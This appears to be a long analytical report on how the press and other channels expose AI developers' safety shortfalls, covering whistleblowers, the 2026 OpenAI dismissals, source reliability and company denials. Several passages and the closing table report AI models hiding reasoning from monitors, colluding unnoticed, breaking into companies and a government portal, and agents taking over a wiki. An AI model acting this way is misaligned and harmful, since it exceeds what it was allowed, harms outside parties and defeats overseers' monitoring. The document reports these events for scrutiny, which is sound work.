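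Employees most often cite conscience as their motive. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", as AFP reported in The Standard. Both men spoke under their own names, so readers could judge their motives.

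Rivalry is harder to detect. An employee whose team lost a fight over money may want the public to know that the winners were wrong, and a former employee may now work for a competitor. Kahn's sources on the superalignment team had lost such a fight. A source's grudge doesn't make a claim false, but it gives a reporter good reason to ask for a document that supports it.

### What they can lose

The most obvious risk is dismissal, and the reason for a dismissal is often unclear. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her objections were unrelated to her departure and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but other employees may take the case as a warning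 either way.

Talking to reporters can also cost employees money. OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel vested equity after Vox exposed its exit agreements in 2024. But equity normally vests over several years, and dismissed employees usually lose whatever has not yet vested.

A company can also sue. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, over alleged theft of trade secrets, which they deny. The case shows that a technology company will sue individuals over confidential designs, though it concerns a competitor rather than the press. Anyone who gives a reporter a model's design could face a similar claim.

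Career damage is harder to measure. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a safety researcher with a reputation for leaking has few comparable employers left. A researcher wrongly suspected of leaking has the same problem.

### The Astra story and the leak investigation

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The fullest account so far of what followed is the Wall Street Journal's, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

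The story was about safety as well as engineering, because a model that writes out less of its reasoning is harder to monitor. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight of its agents. In general, a model with recurrent depth passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

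Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" in a post on X. He also said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. By "confused," he could have meant that Astra did not hide more of its thinking, or only that The Information had misunderstood how the model worked. The first meaning is less likely because, according to the letter from Senator Blumenthal's office, OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor.

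Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called several employees into meetings and asked three of them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and both Balesni and Korbak had dealt with him through their work. Over the summer Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki, and later helped write a similar proposal. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack,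 and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs.

The security officers found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called Korbak, Balesni and Wang to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The company confirmed on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people, without naming them.

### The two accounts of the dismissals

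OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR they had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a 9 October note, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, OpenAI's research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps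 individual employment matters private.

The researchers said OpenAI had given them no written explanation and that its stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had shared his proposal with Greenblatt only with authorisation and after removing company secrets. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, she said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself.

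No public evidence shows that Korbak, Balesni or Wang spoke to The Information. All three deny it, and OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, not of talking to that publication. Greenblatt also denies being a source for the story, and he told the Journal that he never gives reporters confidential information. These denials do not settle the matter, because a real source would probably deny it too, and The Information has good reason to protect its sources. But the burden of proof is on anyone who says that any of the four was the source.

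Both accounts of the dismissals may also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved channels while believing that their work required it, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because it suspected a leak. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI has fired other people for using them. Disappearing messages have also left both sides worse off, because a deleted message cannot be used to prove a breach or to clear the person who sent it.

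The researchers' public criticism does not clearly support either side. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI did not fire them immediately for these posts, which supports its claim to tolerate dissent. But it fired them within about three weeks, and people who already distrusted the company noticed the timing.

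The newsletter writer thezvi argued in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's record had earned it little benefit of the doubt, but he accepted that there could be legal, ethical and practical reasons for its silence. OpenAI could still give each researcher a private written statement of the rule they had broken and the information involved, and let them decide whether to publish it. Balesni invited the company to do this and predicted that it would not.

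### Aschenbrenner in 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against foreign espionage was inadequate, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. According to his account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He said that before his dismissal, OpenAI questioned him about his views on security and his team's loyalty to the company. In a podcast interview, he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.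 OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

In both years OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and the researchers replied that the real reason was their views on safety. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it had fired him specifically for sending a particular document, so the public could consider whether that deserved dismissal. In 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders much less information to assess.

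### Which disclosures the law protects

California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, to law enforcement, or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it, but not employees who give the same information to a newspaper or a private organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, explaining this limit after the dismissals.

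Since January 2026, SB 53 has partly closed a different gap by protecting safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any investigation.

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. It covers current and former employees as well as contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). According to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

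| | Whom it protects | Subject of the report | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking | Government, law enforcement, employer |
| SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage serious AI risks | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, employer |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, Justice Department, employer |

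None of the three would protect a person for talking to a reporter. They also would not cover a disclosure to METR or Redwood Research, so Nolan concluded that the dismissed researchers probably would not legally qualify as whistleblowers.

But Korbak and Balesni had also raised their concerns inside OpenAI, and California law can protect internal reports. If those concerns met the legal definition of a serious danger and OpenAI fired the two men for raising them, the dismissals could be unlawful, even though the law does not protect messages to Greenblatt. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI would struggle to prove this without saying what the breach of trust was.

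The federal bill has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming leaders have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

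Congress could also reduce the existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules, according to the office of one of the package's authors, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). SB 53 is one of those laws, so Californian employees could lose its whistleblower provisions unless Congress keeps them or passes an equivalent.

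### The complaint to the SEC

A legal right to report is of little use to people who are afraid to use it because of a contract. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices investment markets. The SEC bars companies from hindering anyone who tries to report possible securities violations to it, and it pays rewards for some reports.

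According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate and fine the company. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

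This complaint went beyond the criticism clause that Vox had exposed. An employee who can't criticise a company publicly may still be able to warn a regulator, but one who needs the company's permission to do so has lost that route too. The complaint's claims were allegations, not findings, but they are part of the reason for the federal bill. Senator Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter AI workers from disclosing information to the government.

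### Should the law protect disclosures to outsiders?

Bullock said that disclosures to private safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. He was speaking generally, and said he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

There are good reasons to agree with him. The design of a leading model can be worth billions of dollars, and a competitor that learns it doesn't need to repeat the research. A foreign government might want it too, as Aschenbrenner had warned. Government officials usually have legal duties to protect confidential information, but a private group has only the duties it has agreed to. If the law let employees choose which outsiders to trust, companies would probably share fewer secrets with their safety staff.

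Publishing a design could also make the world less safe. If The Information was right that Astra's technique makes a model more powerful and harder to monitor, its story showed competitors that the approach was worth trying. Pachocki's worry about a race to build such models is a reason for secrecy unrelated to OpenAI's profits. Anthropic similarly tells employees not to share model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, even though it has given METR "employee-like access" to its systems.

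The main counterargument is that a fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. If a design makes a model harder to monitor, the public has an interest in knowing that, even if it doesn't need the engineering details. Balesni's proposal suggests that the two can often be separated, since he says he removed the secrets and kept the argument. A law could likewise protect people who tell outsiders about a danger but not people who hand over the design.

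Such a law would be hard to apply. "Astra hides more of its reasoning" is a safety warning, but it also gives an engineer at another company a useful hint. An employee would have to guess how a court would rule, and could lose their job if they guessed wrong.

OpenAI has objected to an employer searching personal devices. On 27 November it filed counterclaims accusing Apple of continuing to access former employees' personal devices and accounts to "monitor and ensnare" people who leave for competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked its own researchers to unlock their phones. OpenAI asked current employees for access, while it accuses Apple of looking without permission, but an employee may not feel free to refuse during a leak investigation.

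### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or "to talk to third parties". He, Balesni and Wang wrote in their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees that the dismissals had left staff unsure which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. OpenAI says that it encourages such debate and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

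The claim of a chilling effect comes from people in dispute with the company, who were reporting what unnamed colleagues had told them. It is plausible, because people tend to become more careful when a colleague loses a job for unclear reasons. But nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of how many have stopped speaking to evaluators. Kokotajlo had also described a "chilling effect" at the company in an interview with Fortune (2024), but he was talking about attempts to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

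Some people kept talking to reporters. Less than two months after the dismissals, Mills had more than two dozen sources for her Axios story, including OpenAI employees. Her story doesn't show how many others refused, and the researchers' claim was mainly about contact with outside evaluators and speaking up inside the company. The dismissals may have made official channels seem more dangerous without making anonymous ones seem any worse, in which case OpenAI's effort to stop leaks could lead to more of them.

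The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With a written rule, the next person assigned to work with METR would know whether a Signal message could get them fired, though the rule would not prove that the company had treated the researchers fairly.

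## How reliable are these stories, and how do the denials fare?

The employees who know most about a developer's safety work have good reasons to stay anonymous. Readers can't question an anonymous source, so they have to judge a story by the kind of evidence behind it, the company's reply, and what comes out later. Much has since come out about OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit over its move away from being a charity put former executives and directors under oath.

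### What each kind of evidence can establish

A published document is usually the best evidence, because readers can compare the reporter's account with the text. When Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, it settled the question of what departing employees had to sign, though no contract could show what Altman knew.

A document that a reporter has seen but not published is a little weaker as evidence, because readers must trust that it is genuine and that the reporter quoted it fairly. Meta confirmed that the document containing its chatbot rules was authentic, but readers still depended on Reuters' choice of passages.

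The type of document also matters. A contract or rulebook is itself the thing in dispute, whereas a memo is one person's account of events, and publishing it doesn't make it more accurate. In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Tech Brew noted that The New Yorker later drew on his memos. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written this one.

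The memo is therefore genuine, but much of it is second-hand. In October 2025 Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when he wrote it. He also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman says Y Combinator did not fire him.

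Accounts from several people with direct knowledge are the next most reliable evidence. The Associated Press requires an anonymous source to be credible and to have direct knowledge. Reuters (2015) tells reporters in its handbook that two or more sources are better than one, and asks them to weigh each unnamed source's track record, position and motive. People who were present can establish that OpenAI refused a request for chips or tested a model for a week, but they are less reliable on why it did so.

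A single second-hand source is the weakest of the four. Reuters will run a story from one anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, and if that person has direct knowledge. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, Sutskever replied that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

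Some evidence doesn't fit this ranking. An executive's on-the-record admission, such as Saachi Jain's about GPT-6.1 Astra, can be stronger than many documents. Other people could try to reproduce the Wall Street Journal's conversations with Meta's chatbots, at least until Meta changed the bots.

### Why eight sources may not be eight observations

The Financial Times had eight sources for its story on OpenAI's shortened safety tests. Their accounts would amount to eight separate observations if each source had worked on a different test and run out of time, but only one if a single source had run out of time and told the other seven.

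Whether witnesses are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent witness doubles the odds that the claim is true, so one makes them 2 to 1 and eight make them 256 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If all eight are repeating the same person, the odds stay close to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If they form two groups that each repeat one person, the odds are about 4 to 1, or 80%. People who repeat a claim may add some evidence, since they know their informant and have chosen to believe them, but much less than another independent witness would.

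Sutskever's memo shows how easily one witness can look like several. It mentioned events involving Lightcap, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, so a director might have thought that all three had confirmed the account. He testified that he had not spoken to any of them about these events, because it "didn't occur" to him and he fully believed Murati. He had suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew, among others, but did not know whether they had.

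Sources may also share a motive. The Canadian Journalism Foundation cites the New York Times' reporting before the Iraq war, when one source heavily invested in regime change gave Judith Miller stories about weapons of mass destruction. Several disappointed safety researchers could similarly give a reporter the same one-sided view, even if each is honest.

The Financial Times' group of sources had some protection against this because it included both OpenAI staff and outside testers, who had different employers and different things to lose. But anonymity hides how the sources are connected. A newspaper could state, without naming anyone, how many of its sources saw the events themselves and how many heard about them from others.

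### The Q* letter

The best-known story about OpenAI that has held up badly is Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). The board had fired Altman on 17 November 2023 with little public explanation, and he returned within days after more than 700 employees threatened to leave. The Reuters story, published later that month, offered a reason for the firing.

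Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, before the firing, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. The discovery involved a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-Star". One of the two said that a new model could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students when given vast computing resources, and that this had made researchers very optimistic about its future.

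Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, could not verify what Q* could do, and got no answer from the staff who wrote the letter. It also said its sources did not specify the danger the letter described, so a careful reader could see how little evidence there was. But Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "key developments" before the firing, and it ended the story by quoting Altman's remark about a recent advance and noting that the board fired him a day later. Readers could infer from that ending that the two events were connected, although the timing alone does not show that they were.

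OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. One source said the company then acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff. A spokesperson said the message, from Murati, only alerted staff to certain media stories and did not comment on their accuracy.

Soon afterwards, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that the company's research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. A week later, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that the board had not received a letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. The Verge's source may have been one of these two, so the denials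 came from either two or three people.

People close to the directors should know what the directors received and why they acted, though they may have had reasons to play down a frightening letter. When Helen Toner left the board, she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Robison (2023) reported. OpenAI's later independent review concluded that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2024). But the review produced no written report, so outsiders can't examine its evidence.

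The directors' testimony in Musk's case is better evidence. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, gave similar reasons and added that senior leaders had brought concerns to the board (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so a discovery made that autumn can't have given him the idea, though it could have affected the timing.

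Reuters' story contained three claims. The project was real. Altman called the affair "an unfortunate leak", according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*, and people familiar with the project confirmed that it existed but doubted that it was much of a breakthrough. Whether researchers sent the letter is unresolved. The claim that the letter helped bring down Altman has held up worst, because three of the directors who voted to fire him gave other reasons under oath.

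### What else the lawsuit checked

Sutskever's pre-trial testimony also provided a small check on the Wall Street Journal's March 2025 account of the firing, written by its reporter Keach Hagey. OpenAI's lawyer read parts of it to Sutskever, who said that he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. He confirmed that he had been waiting for the board to change so that Altman could be removed. But he corrected a line claiming that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The error concerned his expectations, which Hagey's sources were less able to observe than his plan.

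Murati's testimony supported a more serious allegation. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review, which she understood to be false. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without such a review. Sutskever had written about the same model in his memo, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him before the trial whether it had gone through the internal safety board, he said he didn't know. An expert on non-profit governance called the alleged conduct unacceptable, but Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume it had happened.

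Of these three witnesses, only Murati spoke from direct knowledge. She was also under oath, so her testimony carries more weight than Sutskever's memo. But she was Sutskever's source, so the two don't count as separate witnesses. She testified more broadly that Altman had said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner and McCauley add independent support, because they described Altman's lack of candour from their own dealings with him.

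Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) noted after two weeks that no decisive document had appeared and that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict decided Musk's legal claims, not the accuracy of the news stories, and it does not establish how much computing power OpenAI's safety team received or how long the company tested GPT-4o.

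### How the denials fared

Companies have dealt with these stories in five main ways. They have confirmed the facts and added a correction, denied that their leaders knew, disputed what the facts meant, called the report inaccurate, or not responded. Several companies did more than one.

| Investigation | Evidence type | Number of sources | Form of the company's reply | What later evidence showed |
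|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Q* letter (2023) | Insiders; letter not seen | 2 | Silence, then attack on accuracy | Three directors gave other reasons for the firing |
| Vox, exit agreements (2024) | Published documents | Unknown | Confirmation with correction; denial of knowledge | OpenAI's memo confirmed the terms; what Altman knew is unsettled |
| Fortune, computing pledge (2024) | Insiders | About 6 | Silence, then denial of the interpretation | Four people gave the New Yorker an estimate of 1% to 2% |
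| Washington Post, GPT-4o tests (2024) | Insiders and a company representative | 3, plus the representative | Denial of the interpretation | Fortune's sources recalled nine days, not a week |
| Financial Times, shorter tests (2025) | Insiders, outside testers and a gap in a published report | 8 | Denial of the interpretation | METR called its three weeks with o3 "relatively short" |
| Wall Street Journal, Meta's chatbots (2025) | Reporters' tests and staff accounts | Unknown | Denial of the interpretation; attack on accuracy | Meta's own rules allowed romantic talk with children |
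| Reuters, Meta's rules (2025) | Internal document, quoted | 1 document | Confirmation with correction; denial of knowledge | Meta deleted the passages but kept the new version private |
| The Information, Astra's technique (2026) | Leaked information | Unknown | Attack on accuracy | A senator's letter cited OpenAI's admission that Astra would be harder to monitor |
| Wall Street Journal, Gemini break-ins (2026) | Facts that Google confirmed | Unknown | Confirmation with correction | No outside check on Google's claim of no damage |
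| Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Named executive | At least 1 | Confirmation | OpenAI described the release as delayed |
| Axios, unreleased models (2026) | Staff interviews | More than 24 | Silence on the central claim | Too recent |

OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed a story and added a correction. All three admissions have stood. The corrections are less certain. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, Meta said the passages contradicted its real policies, and Google said its model had done no damage. Nobody has disproved these claims, but the proof would be in company records that outsiders can't see.

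The companies' own paperwork made two denials of knowledge harder to believe but did not refute them. Altman told staff at a company meeting that he had not known of the exit terms, according to Futurism. Vox then published papers he had signed. Meta made a similar claim about its senior policy staff.

In four of their replies, the companies disputed what the facts meant, and only one of these replies has mostly held up. It was OpenAI's claim that a week was enough to test GPT-4o, and no one has shown that the tests missed a danger. OpenAI's answer to the Financial Times was partly successful, because automation could explain the shorter tests but not the missing fine-tuning results. The New Yorker's much lower estimate has weakened OpenAI's defence of its computing pledge. Meta called the Journal's test conversations "hypothetical", but four months later Reuters showed that the company's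 written rules allowed some of the same behaviour.

Of the three challenges to the stories' accuracy, OpenAI's denial that a warning from researchers led to Altman's firing has held up. Pachocki's description of the Astra story as "confused" has held up less well, because OpenAI had acknowledged the story's main safety point. The dispute over whether Zuckerberg resisted safeguards for Meta's chatbots is unresolved.

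A company's silence has been a poor guide to whether a story is accurate. OpenAI at first said nothing to Fortune about its computing pledge or to Reuters about Q*. Fortune's story has since gained support, while Reuters's has lost it.

These eleven stories are too few and too unevenly chosen to give a general success rate for denials. Seven are about OpenAI. Editors also presumably drop some stories when a company's answer convinces them, so the best denials may never appear in print.

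### The outlets' own interests

Many publishers that investigate AI companies also do business with them. In an August 2026 article on how OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of models during tests, the Washington Post noted in parentheses that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* and kept the note. The note leaves out how much money is involved and what each side gets.

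The article reported that OpenAI's staff had not noticed their models colluding for weeks, and it quoted a professor who said the companies "don't know what they're doing". This criticism counts against the idea that the partnership leads to favorable coverage, but it is limited evidence. A commercial tie could also discourage editors from assigning a story in the first place, and readers would never know.

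Axios has disclosed more. Its article *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to fund the expansion of Axios's local news service to several new markets, including Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. A note with the article disclosed a licensing and technology agreement between the two companies. Axios later published two of the most damaging stories of the autumn, Mills's reports on the tens of thousands of security incidents and on employees' fears about unreleased models.

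Other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, including The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital. A publisher suing a company may gain from making it look careless, while one that licenses articles to the company may gain from its success. Because these interests conflict, a fact that both a business partner and an opponent of OpenAI have independently confirmed is unlikely to be the product of either interest.

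OpenAI has gone further than licensing by buying the technology talk show TBPN, a purchase that a commentator at The Decoder called "lobbying dressed up as journalism". In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training for journalists, beginning with the journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. Both moves add to the company's influence over how people report on AI, though neither gives it a say over the Post or Axios.

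### OpenAI's complaint about funded reporting

Philanthropists also pay for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published in Semafor, reported that Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information had taken its fellows. Tarbell's backers include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

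The arrangement became controversial after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's treatment of its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits had received subpoenas in OpenAI's legal fight with Musk and considered the subpoenas a form of intimidation. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was helping to pay the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure to the article.

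OpenAI had a good case on disclosure. Readers deserved to know about the connection from the start, and learned of it only because the company objected. The subpoenas reflected a similar suspicion. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said they were meant to expose conflicts of interest among the company's critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

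A broader complaint is that donors who think AI is dangerous can skew coverage without ordering a story, by paying for reporters who agree with them and placing them in newsrooms too short of money to refuse. The donors also fund advocacy groups, whose staff give those reporters quotations and tips. Each article may be accurate, but together they tell the public more about AI's dangers than a newsroom spending its own money would have chosen to print. Some of the most damaging material also comes from competitors. The New Yorker used more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took while he worked at OpenAI.

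Tarbell responds that a strict firewall separates its funders from its fellows' work, and that the host newsrooms have complete control. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors direct the fellows. A firewall stops donors from interfering with stories but doesn't affect which reporters or subjects receive money, so it leaves the broader complaint largely unanswered.

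Tani offered some evidence against that complaint too, writing that fellows had produced stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. To measure the effect properly, someone would need to track which AI stories a newsroom chose before and after it took a fellow or signed a licensing deal, and compare them with the choices of similar newsrooms that did neither.

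Funding affects which stories appear more than it affects whether a particular story is true. As Tani described it, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the NBC article, not to its reporting. The wording of an exit contract is the same no matter who funded the reporter who found it. The reporter's interests matter more in a story like the one about Q*, because readers can't identify the sources or read the letter and have to trust someone else's judgement of them.

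Even disinterested advice on the subject is hard to find. When Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in non-profit media about the fellowships, they declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

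## Is the press really the main channel?

To test whether the press is the main way the public learns of AI developers' safety shortfalls, one has to count the shortfalls that came out by every route and note who disclosed each one first. Checking that press reports are accurate is not enough, because the public might still learn of most shortfalls in some other way.

The table below lists nineteen shortfalls that became public between January 2024 and November 2026. In each, a named developer fell short of something it had promised or implied about safety. Each case had to be supported by a published document, the developer's confirmation or more than one person's account.

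Credit goes to whoever first made the specific gap public. For example, four days before Fortune's story, Jan Leike complained that his team was short of computing power, but Fortune was first to report that OpenAI had not delivered the promised 20%. Each episode appears once, no matter how many accounts followed.

These rules exclude some well-known stories. They exclude Axios' tens of thousands of incidents because nobody has split them into separate cases, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company kept to its own standard. They also exclude the conversation about skipping a safety review because Mira Murati is the only direct witness to it.

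Break-ins by AI models count as safety shortfalls because the developers had implied that they could control their models. In 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI made "significant efforts to ensure safety is built into our systems at all levels", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that Anthropic aimed to lead in making AI "safer and more controllable".

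| First public account | Developer | Shortfall | Who gave it | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Exit terms threatening earned equity | Press (Vox) | About 5 years |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Computing power withheld from safety team | Press (Fortune) | Up to 10 months |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | One-week tests of GPT-4o | Press (Washington Post) | About 2 months |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Alleged contract limits on telling regulators | Press (Washington Post) | Unknown |
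| April 2025 | Google | No model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Press, from public records | Weeks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Hurried tests and missing fine-tuning results | Press (Financial Times) | Still going on |
| April 2025 | Meta | Chatbots' sexual role-play with minors' accounts | Press (Wall Street Journal) | Still going on |
| August 2025 | Meta | Rules allowing romantic talk with children | Press (Reuters) | In force until that month |
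| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disputed lack of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Watchdog group (Midas Project) | Weeks at most |
| 16 July 2026 | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Injured company | Under a week |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | Developer | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| 4 August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Agents' actions against real people in a UK test | Outside evaluator | 7 to 10 days |
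| By August 2026 | Meta | Break-in at a real company during a test | Developer | Unknown |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents' takeover of a German wiki | Outside researchers, through Reuters | About 4 months from its start |
| 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | Six cases of unexpected model behaviour | Developer | Unknown |
| 18 September 2026 | Google | Gemini's break-ins at three companies | Press (Wall Street Journal) | About 4 months |
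| 24 September 2026 | OpenAI | Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | Government | 14 weeks |
| 25 September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents' conduct on US government websites | Developer | Unknown |
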